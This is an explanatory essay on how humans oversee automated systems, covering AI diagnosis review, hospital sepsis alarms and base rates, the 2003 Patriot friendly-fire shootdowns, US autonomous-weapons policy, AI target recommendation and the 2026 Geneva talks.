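Suppose an AI diagnoses 83 of 100 cases correctly and a doctor reviews its answers. Correcting 6 of the 17 mistakes would be a good performance on cases this hard, but if the doctor also changes 8 of the right answers to wrong ones, the final score drops to 81. A doctor who corrects 6 mistakes must spoil fewer than 6 right answers to improve on the AI's score. If the AI were right in 95 per cent of cases, the share of its mistakes that the doctor corrected would have to be more than 19 times the share of its right answers that the doctor spoiled.

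In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, participants with a 90 per cent accurate AI scored 81 per cent, less than the AI alone. A 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI combinations found similar losses on average. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one cause, which is that doctors often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their own first impressions. The same doctor can also show the opposite tendency, automation bias.

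The formula doesn't account for the fact that some mistakes in a clinic are worse than others, or that the doctor and the AI see different evidence. In Microsoft's exercises, another program held the case record and answered each question. A real patient may forget a symptom or be embarrassed to mention it, and someone has to feel the abdomen and notice that the patient looks worse than an hour ago. A doctor who disagrees after re-reading the AI's evidence will often be wrong, but one who has found something the AI didn't have should give it that information and see whether the diagnosis changes, or order a test that would settle the matter.

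If the AI system makes the diagnosis, the doctor's main jobs would be to collect reliable information, decide with the patient which treatment is worth its risks, and carry out that treatment. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the machine gathers information and the person makes the diagnosis.

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston have tested Google's AI system AMIE with real patients. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, AMIE talked to patients before urgent appointments, took their histories, offered possible diagnoses and wrote a summary for the doctor. Other clinicians monitored the conversations and could step in. They stopped none of the 98 conversations for safety reasons, though they recorded one invented statement and clarified something in five cases. This is encouraging for a first trial, but with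 so few conversations, the true rate of safety stops could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Microsoft also plans to test its system, MAI-DxO, at the same hospital.

### Reading without a doctor

If review can lower accuracy, some cases might be better off without it, as the legal scholar Nicholson Price argues in an article summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). A system that needs a specialist to check every answer is of little use where there are no specialists. Price wants regulators to test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, to measure its own performance, and experts to check random samples once it is in use.

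Even so, the American regulator, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). There are good reasons for this review. The AI may be used with a new scanner or a kind of patient it wasn't trained on, and the doctor may know something that is missing from the record. Someone also has to answer to the patient when the diagnosis is wrong. In a press release quoted by TechTarget, Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Beth Israel Deaconess institute, said research suggests that patients' trust in medical AI comes from their relationships with human providers.

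These reasons support keeping doctors involved, but most don't support having a doctor approve every output. A new scanner could cause the same error for hundreds of patients, and the heart-sound experiment suggests that the doctors approving each case might not notice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a radiologist who corrects one report from people who follow the system's results over weeks and can have it retrained. Those people are much better placed to find such an error.

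Doctors can also review only some of an AI system's cases. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* examines a system that reads prostate scans, rules out cancer by itself only in clear cases, and sends uncertain ones to a radiologist. Staff can override the system or escalate a case if the image is poor. This extends MASAI's approach by giving the easiest cases no reader instead of one.

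MASAI does not show that this step is safe in breast screening. Its lead author, Jessie Gommers, said in the announcement of the final results, quoted by AJMC, that the results don't support replacing radiologists, since at least one still read every examination. The Norwegian figures allow a rough estimate of what that reader contributed. If about 13 per cent of the 338 cancers found at screening in MASAI also scored below 10, removing the reader from all examinations with those scores could have missed about 44 cancers. Removing the reader from only the lowest-scoring examinations would probably miss far fewer, and researchers could test this by randomly assigning low-scoring examinations to one reader or none.

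Price's random checks would not be enough on their own in such a programme because so few of the women screened have cancer. Suppose an AI clears 10,000 women and misses 10 cancers. If radiologists re-read a random 500 of those examinations, there is about a 60 per cent chance that the sample contains none of the ten. It would be more informative to mix mammograms with known cancers into the AI's daily work, re-read the cases that came closest to its threshold, and look up the score the AI had given each woman who later had an interval cancer.

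## Nurses and ward doctors who answer automated alarms

Automated ward alarms interrupt staff who are busy with something else. A nurse may be giving one patient an injection when a computer calculates that another patient is getting worse. A doctor who uses AI for diagnosis, by contrast, is already looking at the case. The ward system gathers and analyses the data and determines when to alert staff, who choose and carry out the treatment. The designer mainly has to settle how strong the signs must be before an alarm goes off, who receives it and what that person should do.

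The nurse needs to know which patient the alarm is for, what has changed and how soon someone must check on the patient. The doctor may be covering several wards and needs to know what the nurse found at the bedside. Both need to know whether a colleague is already responding to the alarm.

Much of the research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites studies linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 per cent increase in deaths. Early sepsis is hard to recognise because fever and a fast pulse are also common in patients who don't have it.

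### Why most alarms are false

Whether an alarm is likely to be real depends on the detector and on the base rate. Let *H* be the hit rate, the share of real events that set off an alarm. Let *F* be the false-alarm rate, the share of cases without an event that set one off anyway, and let *b* be the base rate. Then:

share of alarms that are real = *H* × *b* / (*H* × *b* + *F* × (1 − *b*))

The National Research Council panel gave an example with a hit rate of 99.9 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5.9 per cent. The table applies those figures to 10,000 patients at two base rates.

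| Base rate | Real events | Alarms for real events | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 589 | About 1 in 60 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 999 | 531 | 65% |

The detector is equally good in both rows. A perfect hit rate would barely change the first row, because almost all of its alarms come from the 9,990 patients without the event. For half of those alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent. Designers can lower that rate by raising the alarm threshold, but the detector then misses more real events.

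Suppose the first row describes a general ward and the second an intensive care unit. In intensive care, an alarm is more likely to be right than wrong, and the nurse has only one or two patients, so it makes sense to examine the patient and call a doctor immediately. On the ward, nurses following the same rule would call a doctor unnecessarily about 59 times for every real case. The ward needs a higher threshold or a quick first check, such as repeating the patient's blood pressure.

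A real detector seldom performs equally well in both places. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that one widely used model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Very ill patients without sepsis can look much like patients who have it. A hospital should therefore measure false alarms in each unit before setting that unit's threshold.

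### Two early sepsis systems

That model came from Epic, an American company that sells patient-record software. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021, when Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested it on past hospital stays in Michigan. Johns Hopkins researchers developed another system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), and studied it in five hospitals between 2018 and 2020.

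| | Epic's first model | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 38,455 | 469,419 |
| Stays with sepsis | 7% | 2% |
| Stays with an alert | 18% | 7% |
| Sepsis cases that set off an alert (sensitivity) | 33% | 82% |
| Stays with an alert in which the patient had sepsis | 12% | 25% |
| Alerts that a clinician evaluated | No figure | 89% |
| Evaluated alerts that the clinician confirmed as sepsis | No figure | 38% |

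TREWS's alerts were more reliable even though sepsis was rarer in its hospitals, so the base rate can't explain its advantage. The comparison is still rough because the two teams defined sepsis differently. The Michigan team also left out alerts that came too late to be useful, while the TREWS figure counts every sepsis case with an alert.

In Michigan, the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without it 63 per cent of the time, compared with 76 to 83 per cent in Epic's own tests. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated it from when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients,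 in which the model looked accurate mainly when it could use data from tests and treatments that doctors had ordered because they suspected sepsis.

The number of false alarms also depends on how staff respond. If clinicians examined each patient only after the first alert, they would examine about 8 patients for each one who developed sepsis during the stay. If they instead responded to every high score, looking for sepsis that would develop within four hours, they would need 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic replied, correctly, that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. But the model missed two-thirds of cases even at that threshold, and would have missed more at a higher one.

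Roy Adams and colleagues published the best-known results on TREWS in 2022. They studied 6,877 patients with sepsis who had an alert before they received antibiotics. After statistical adjustment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others.

This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide because every patient in the comparison had an alert. The study compares patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed quickly with the rest, so it provides little evidence about what would have happened without TREWS. Clinicians dismissed alerts more often when patients lacked typical symptoms, and during evening and night shifts. Those patients may have been more likely to die for other reasons, and the researchers could adjust only for differences that appeared in the records. A doctor who confirmed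 an alert quickly might also have spotted the sepsis without it.

The confirmations are also hard to interpret because about half were for patients who did not meet the researchers' later definition of sepsis. That definition may have missed real cases, or some patients may have received antibiotics they didn't need.

### What randomised trials found

The largest randomised trial of a sepsis alert, SCREEN, took place on wards in five Saudi hospitals and was published in 2025. The alert went off when a patient had at least two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours. It ran silently on every ward at first, and the researchers then made it visible to staff on one group of wards after another, in random order.

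Critical Care Reviews reports that, among 60,055 patients, 3.2 per cent died in hospital with the visible alert and 3.1 per cent without it. After adjustment for changes over time and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15 per cent lower with the alert. Some adjustment was necessary because the later periods, when more wards had the alert, included more patients with COVID-19. But a benefit that appears only after adjustment is less convincing than one visible in the raw figures. More patients in the alert group needed resuscitation or began dialysis, and more caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotic treatment.

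Other trials suggest that an alert helps most when it changes what staff do. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a trial in which about 39 per cent of patients received early treatment for septic shock whether or not staff could see the alert. In a Thai trial reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, an alert reduced the median time to antibiotics from 50 minutes to only 46, because the hospital was already fast.

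A system called CONCERN looks for signs that nurses are already worried about a patient. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* explains that it uses patterns in nurses' records as evidence that they are watching a patient more closely, such as checking a pulse more often than the schedule requires. Sarah Rossetti and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in a randomised trial with more than 60,000 hospital stays, patients in units with the system had about a 36 per cent lower risk of death. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose, perhaps because staff acted sooner. The system depends on experienced nurses checking patients on their own initiative, so a hospital that used it to justify having fewer nurses could weaken the signal.

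### Epic's revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, trained on a clinical definition of sepsis and adjusted to each hospital's own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. To compare the systems, they set each one's threshold to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

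| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Threshold needed, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who set off an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Patients with an alert who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. It typically gave warning between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis, but most alerts were still false. Sepsis was least common at MetroHealth, yet its alerts were more reliable than Michigan's because so few of its patients without sepsis set one off. Alert thresholds differed so much between sites that a hospital can't safely copy another's.

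The alerts were live during the study, so some may have prompted the orders that later counted as evidence of sepsis, making the model look more accurate. The study didn't measure whether patients did better. In all four health systems, alerts were most frequent immediately after admission, when staff are often still examining the patient, so those alerts may add little.

The absence of an alert from such a model is also easy to misread. The model missed 40 per cent of patients who developed sepsis. In all four health systems, at least 97 per cent of patients without an alert did not develop it, but that figure is high largely because most patients never do. A nurse who thinks a patient looks ill shouldn't treat the lack of an alert as a reason to wait. Doing so would be a form of automation bias.

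### Alarm fatigue

People who hear many false alarms may respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts rose significantly even though the hospitals had fewer patients. By April, staff could therefore no longer manage the alerts from a threshold that had been manageable in January, although nobody had changed the software.

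Staff leave many alerts unanswered even in ordinary times. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, an AI system produced alerts for 2,906 ward patients, and staff reassessed or treated only 48 per cent of them within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests were about half as common among the patients who were reassessed or treated as among those who were not. This comparison has the same weakness as the TREWS one, because staff chose which alerts to answer. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for a randomised trial of this kind of system.

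False alarms don't always have this effect. The American air traffic controllers whose conflict alerts were often false showed no sign of ignoring the true ones. But controllers are already watching the aircraft concerned, while a nurse may have to leave one patient to check on another. In the TREWS hospitals, clinicians were less likely to answer an alert promptly after a day with many alerts.

The National Research Council panel suggested warning users in advance that most alarms for rare events will be false. This warning is honest and may stop people from thinking the system is broken, but it doesn't reduce the work. A ward with 30 patients, each scored every 15 minutes as in Epic's system, produces 960 scores in an eight-hour shift. If 5.9 per cent of those scores set off false alarms, there would be about 57 false alarms per shift. At ten minutes each, answering them would take one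 nurse more than nine hours.

Many of those alarms would come from the same few patients, whose scores stay high, so a hospital can silence repeat alarms. Wong and colleagues found that silencing them for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. A patient may also get worse during those hours, so a sharp further rise in the score should still set off an alarm.

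Another option is to set the alarm threshold according to the time staff have. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the medical AI company AITRICS, propose a threshold based on workload in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a similar compromise for an emergency department alert. An earlier tool had produced so many false alarms that clinicians stopped engaging with it. To keep false alarms down, the team chose a threshold that caught 76 per cent of cases, slightly below its target of 80. A threshold that misses a few more cases on paper can be safer than one that triggers alarms nobody answers, but managers should also ask whether the ward has too few nurses.

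### Who should receive the alarm

An alarm should go to someone who can act usefully on it. The bedside nurse can reach the patient quickly and notice things that aren't in the record, such as new confusion. In the hospital described in *Evaluation of antibiotic escalation in response to nurse-driven inpatient sepsis screen*, nurses who find signs of sepsis can take blood for tests and must notify the doctor, but they can't start antibiotics without a doctor's order. If the alarm reaches only the nurse, treatment still depends on the nurse reaching the doctor.

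*Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a randomised trial with 19,116 patients in which alerts went to the nurse manager. The alerts were good at identifying patients who later died or went to intensive care, but sending the alerts didn't improve outcomes. One likely reason is that the manager wasn't at the bedside and couldn't order treatment.

Alerts have worked better when they brought the right people together. In a trial with 598 emergency patients, also covered in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a sepsis warning in the patient's record came with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3. In another hospital study, a high risk score prompted the nurse and doctor to discuss the patient. Patients just above the score threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely to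 need more intensive care than those just below it, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*. The two groups should otherwise be very similar, but the result may not apply to patients with much higher or lower scores.

A central team can also filter alarms before they reach the ward. At Duke University Hospital, specialist nurses monitored a system called Sepsis Watch and phoned emergency doctors about patients who seemed to need treatment. Suppose only 1 alarm in 60 is real, and the central team dismisses 90 per cent of the false alarms and 5 per cent of the real ones. About 1 in 7 of the alarms that reach the ward would then be real. The ward would miss a few real alarms and receive the others some minutes late, which is acceptable for a condition that develops over hours but not for cardiac arrest.

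These considerations suggest a division like this one:

| Alarm | First recipient | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's heart or breathing may have stopped | Bedside nurse and anyone nearby | Go to the patient immediately and call the resuscitation team |
| Possible sepsis on a general ward | Central team, or the bedside nurse if there isn't one | Check the record, then the patient |
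| Possible sepsis that the first check supports | Responsible doctor and bedside nurse together | Examine the patient, then treat or record why not |
| Raised risk later in the stay | Doctor's list for the next ward round | Review without an interruption |

Each alarm also needs a deadline and a second recipient in case the first is busy. In the SCREEN trial, on wards where the alert was visible, nurses acknowledged it for 73 per cent of the patients who set one off, and doctors for 72 per cent. Acknowledging an alert takes one click, so hospitals should also record whether anyone examined the patient.

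Software could do part of the filtering. *Transforming sepsis management* lists an early pilot of COMPOSER-LLM, which adds a language model to a sepsis detector. It caught about 70 per cent of cases, and roughly a third of its alerts were correct. Such a filter can run all night, but nobody on the ward sees the alarms it dismisses, so the central team should review a sample of them, along with every sepsis case that the ward found without an alarm.

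## Weapon crews and commanders who authorise force

A false sepsis alarm takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time, but a false alarm in an air-defence battery can lead to a missile hitting a friendly aircraft. Three groups control such a weapon, mostly at different times. Developers and testers decide years in advance what the computer will treat as a target and what the crew will see. Commanders choose the operating mode and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when a unit may fire. A crew member can then approve or stop each engagement, sometimes within seconds.

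Crew members need to know why the computer has classified an object as hostile and what will happen if nobody intervenes. Commanders need to know which friendly aircraft will cross the area and how often the system mistakes them for missiles. Developers need honest reports of near misses, because a crew can't rewrite the software in combat.

### Designing against an adversary

An enemy can learn how a weapon recognises targets and then use decoys, jam its radio links or imitate friendly aircraft. Error rates from peacetime tests may therefore be lower than those in combat. They are also harder to check because armed forces keep a weapon's weaknesses secret from enemies.

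An enemy can also exploit the time people need to approve each shot. A crew that takes 20 seconds per approval can approve only three shots a minute, so an attacker might send ten missiles at once. Military analysts call this a saturation attack.

Weapons also lack the safe default that many other systems have. A reactor can shut down and a car can stop, but an air-defence battery that holds its fire may let a missile through. Firing is hard to undo because the crew can abort an interceptor only during its short flight.

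### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, and its computer classifies each one. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the operator approves, which corresponds to level 5 on the ten-step scale. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it, which corresponds to level 6.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with the Patriot missile system, much of it as an army psychologist. He traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly, and the Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step. After the war, the Army was overconfident in automatic mode and reduced its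 crews' training and experience.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

| | British Tornado, 22 March | US Navy F/A-18, 2 April |
|---|---|---|
| The computer's classification | Anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars | Ballistic missile |
| Main source of the error | Broad classification criteria and no identification signal | A false track caused by radar interference |
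| Last human action before launch | The crew decided to fire in self-defence | A battalion officer ordered launchers to "ready" |
| Deaths | 2 | 1 |

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), its flight path matched criteria that programmers had based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

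The battery also checked for a reply from the Tornado's IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. A simpler, unencrypted mode might have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery and had a limited view of the surrounding air traffic.

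The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than 10 seconds. The two may be timing different parts of the engagement, but neither explains its figure. Even a minute left little time to ask another unit about the track. The British board thought a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

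US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The case is a warning about relying on human approval, because the people who decided to fire acted within their orders but had little information beyond the computer's mistaken classification.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. When a false ballistic missile appeared, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, this removed the last barrier to firing, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18. Hawley thinks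 the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and a case of hindsight bias, and he doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. His view is persuasive, because the commanders' precaution meant that making a launcher "ready" could also fire it. A display that warned "making a launcher ready will fire at this track" would have helped more than a reprimand.

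### What the reviews concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found three main weaknesses: unreliable identification equipment, poor information sharing between air-defence systems, and largely automatic operation that did not suit the war. Patriot engaged nine real ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

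The number of friendly flights made even rare errors dangerous. The board estimated that the roughly 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times in total. If they did so two million times, an error rate of one in a million would produce two wrong engagements, each of which could kill the aircrew. This is the same base-rate problem as in the hospital ward.

The crews were poorly prepared to catch such errors. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other air traffic had faded. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

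Hawley puts much of the responsibility on people outside the battery. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but developers had not fully fixed the problem and crews' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors but never tested whether they could. Hawley also holds his own profession partly responsible, because specialists in human performance had seen warning signs in test results and had not raised the alarm. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootings as one of four examples of how flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents.

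The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But a 2006 test of new software, with a new centre to coordinate firing decisions, still produced mistaken engagements like those in Iraq. In 2017 Hawley wrote that training was still too short and that soldiers moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient.

### Firing wrongly and failing to fire

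Patriot has also failed to stop a real attack. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile got past a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. The Register (2004) reproduces a government report that blamed a software fault, in which a small timing error grew during more than 100 hours of continuous operation until the system looked for the Scud in the wrong place. A crew veto would not have helped, because a veto can only prevent a launch.

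The two harms pull the firing threshold in opposite directions. Let *p* be the probability that a track is a real missile, *M* the number of people the missile would kill and *W* the number a wrong shot would kill. If interceptors always hit, firing saves lives on average when:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, which means *p* > *W* / (*M* + *W*)

With 28 people in a barracks and 2 in a friendly aircraft, the threshold is 2/30, or about 7 per cent. A battery following this rule would fire at many tracks that were probably friendly. The rule also leaves out the later effects of a wrong shot. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so two wrong shots had left the coalition less protected against real missiles, though luckily no more came.

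The threshold should also depend on the type of track. American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, two of which hit friendly aircraft. Nine of the ten tracks engaged as ballistic missiles were real missiles, while the only track engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. Although these numbers are small, they support using automatic mode for ballistic missiles, with good protection against false tracks, and requiring more evidence before engaging classes that friendly aircraft can easily resemble.

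The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, while Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against a saturation attack, which could overwhelm a crew approving each shot. These positions are compatible if commanders can change the mode as the threat changes and every crew knows which mode is on.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate".

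The directive does give designers and commanders specific duties. They must test weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request input from the operator. The display must make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. This requirement addresses the confusion that led to the F/A-18's loss. The armed services must also certify that operators have been trained to use judgment.

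However, the directive does not require a person to approve every target. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must review some of these weapons before formal development and again before use.

| Type of weapon | Role of the operator | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or a specific group of targets | No |
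| Supervised defence of bases or crewed vehicles against fast or massed attacks by objects such as missiles | Can stop an attack | No |
| Most other autonomous weapons that use lethal force | May have no role after activation | Yes, unless the deputy secretary waives it for urgent military need |

A Patriot system in automatic mode, defending a base from ballistic missiles, seems to fit the second row. The exemption makes sense because such attacks leave little time to respond, but it covers the kind of weapon that has already killed friendly aircrew. The directive also does not ban any particular weapon, as Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters in 2023, according to Breaking Defense.

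The directive did not change in 2025, but on 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, concerned that a hurried revision could put American and allied forces at risk. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to be public as of early December. The 2023 version therefore remains the best guide to the policy.

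Congress may put part of it into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee included the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its draft defence bill for 2027. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the draft doesn't explain what that judgment would look like. But the draft would require the Pentagon to report autonomous weapons incidents to Congress.

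### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners want a stricter standard called meaningful human control. The term has no agreed definition, but supporters generally mean that a person must understand the situation well enough, and have enough time and power, to make a real decision about an attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

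The best argument for the American wording is that the right kind of human involvement depends on the threat. A commander who turns on a ship's missile defence in empty sea, for one hour and only against incoming missiles, has exercised judgment even if nobody approves each shot. Requiring approval for each shot could get the crew killed. The same arrangement over a city would be reckless, and the word "appropriate" lets a policy treat the two cases differently.

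The best argument for meaningful human control is that "appropriate" sets no minimum, and the organisation that wants the weapon also decides what is appropriate. Patriot's history supports this concern. The US had long required "positive human control" of its air-defence systems, but Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined the term and that in practice it could mean little more than having a "warm body" at the controls.

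The stricter standard would have exposed the problem in the Tornado case, where those who fired had formal authority over the launch but lacked the information to make a real decision. But changing the phrase alone would do little, since officials could define "meaningful" just as loosely. Either standard would be stronger with a test that presents crews with a realistic mix of real and false targets. Commanders could then use a mode only if crews stopped enough of the wrong attacks without letting too many missiles through.

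### AI systems that recommend targets

Other military systems use AI to recommend targets but let people decide whether to attack. Evidence about how quickly these people work comes mostly from interviews, because armed forces publish few records.

In 2023 Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that an AI system had produced 100 targets a day during fighting in Gaza in 2021. Analysts had previously produced about 50 a year. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on another Israeli system, Lavender, after interviewing six unnamed intelligence officers. They said it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the Gaza war, and that about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong. They also said an officer might spend only 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man.

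If those figures held for the whole list, one officer could have reviewed it in about 206 hours, and the list would have included about 3,700 people by mistake. The Israeli military disputed the account. It denied using AI to identify militants, described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts had to verify each target independently.

In both accounts, people approved the attacks, so the dispute is over how much they checked. Records of how long each review took and how many recommendations officers rejected could settle much of it. Those records aren't public, so the 20-second figure, though it comes from serious testimony, isn't yet an established average.

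The best-known American figure for approval speed is also one person's estimate. A targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with the Maven system, compared with 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. The estimate doesn't show how much checking colleagues had done beforehand or whether his decisions were right.

Short reviews are harder to justify here than in missile defence. The Patriot crew must decide before an incoming missile arrives, but for many planned strikes commanders could allow more time or reduce the number of targets. If they don't, the reviewer may be blamed for a system they could barely influence, a position the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* applies her idea to AI that shortens the steps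 before an attack from hours to minutes or seconds.

Directive 3000.09 provides little protection against this. It classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous even if software finds and ranks the possible targets, as long as an operator makes the selection. Such weapons don't need senior review, no matter how many recommendations the operator receives.

American military doctrine may also be moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting guidance approved in April 2026 describes a future in which AI starts actions and people monitor them, instead of people starting them. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical decisions. Both statements can be true, because the reply is about current practice.

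### The Geneva talks

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They did so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews.

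The main open question is whether the rules will be binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Some delegations also rejected the word "negotiate", so the mandate refers to developing an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

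Governments also have not yet decided which weapons to ban and which to regulate, though the conference president said the talks would clarify this. Their decision will affect how much control each person must have. A ban on weapons that target people would bind developers, while limits on where and how long a weapon may operate would mostly bind commanders.

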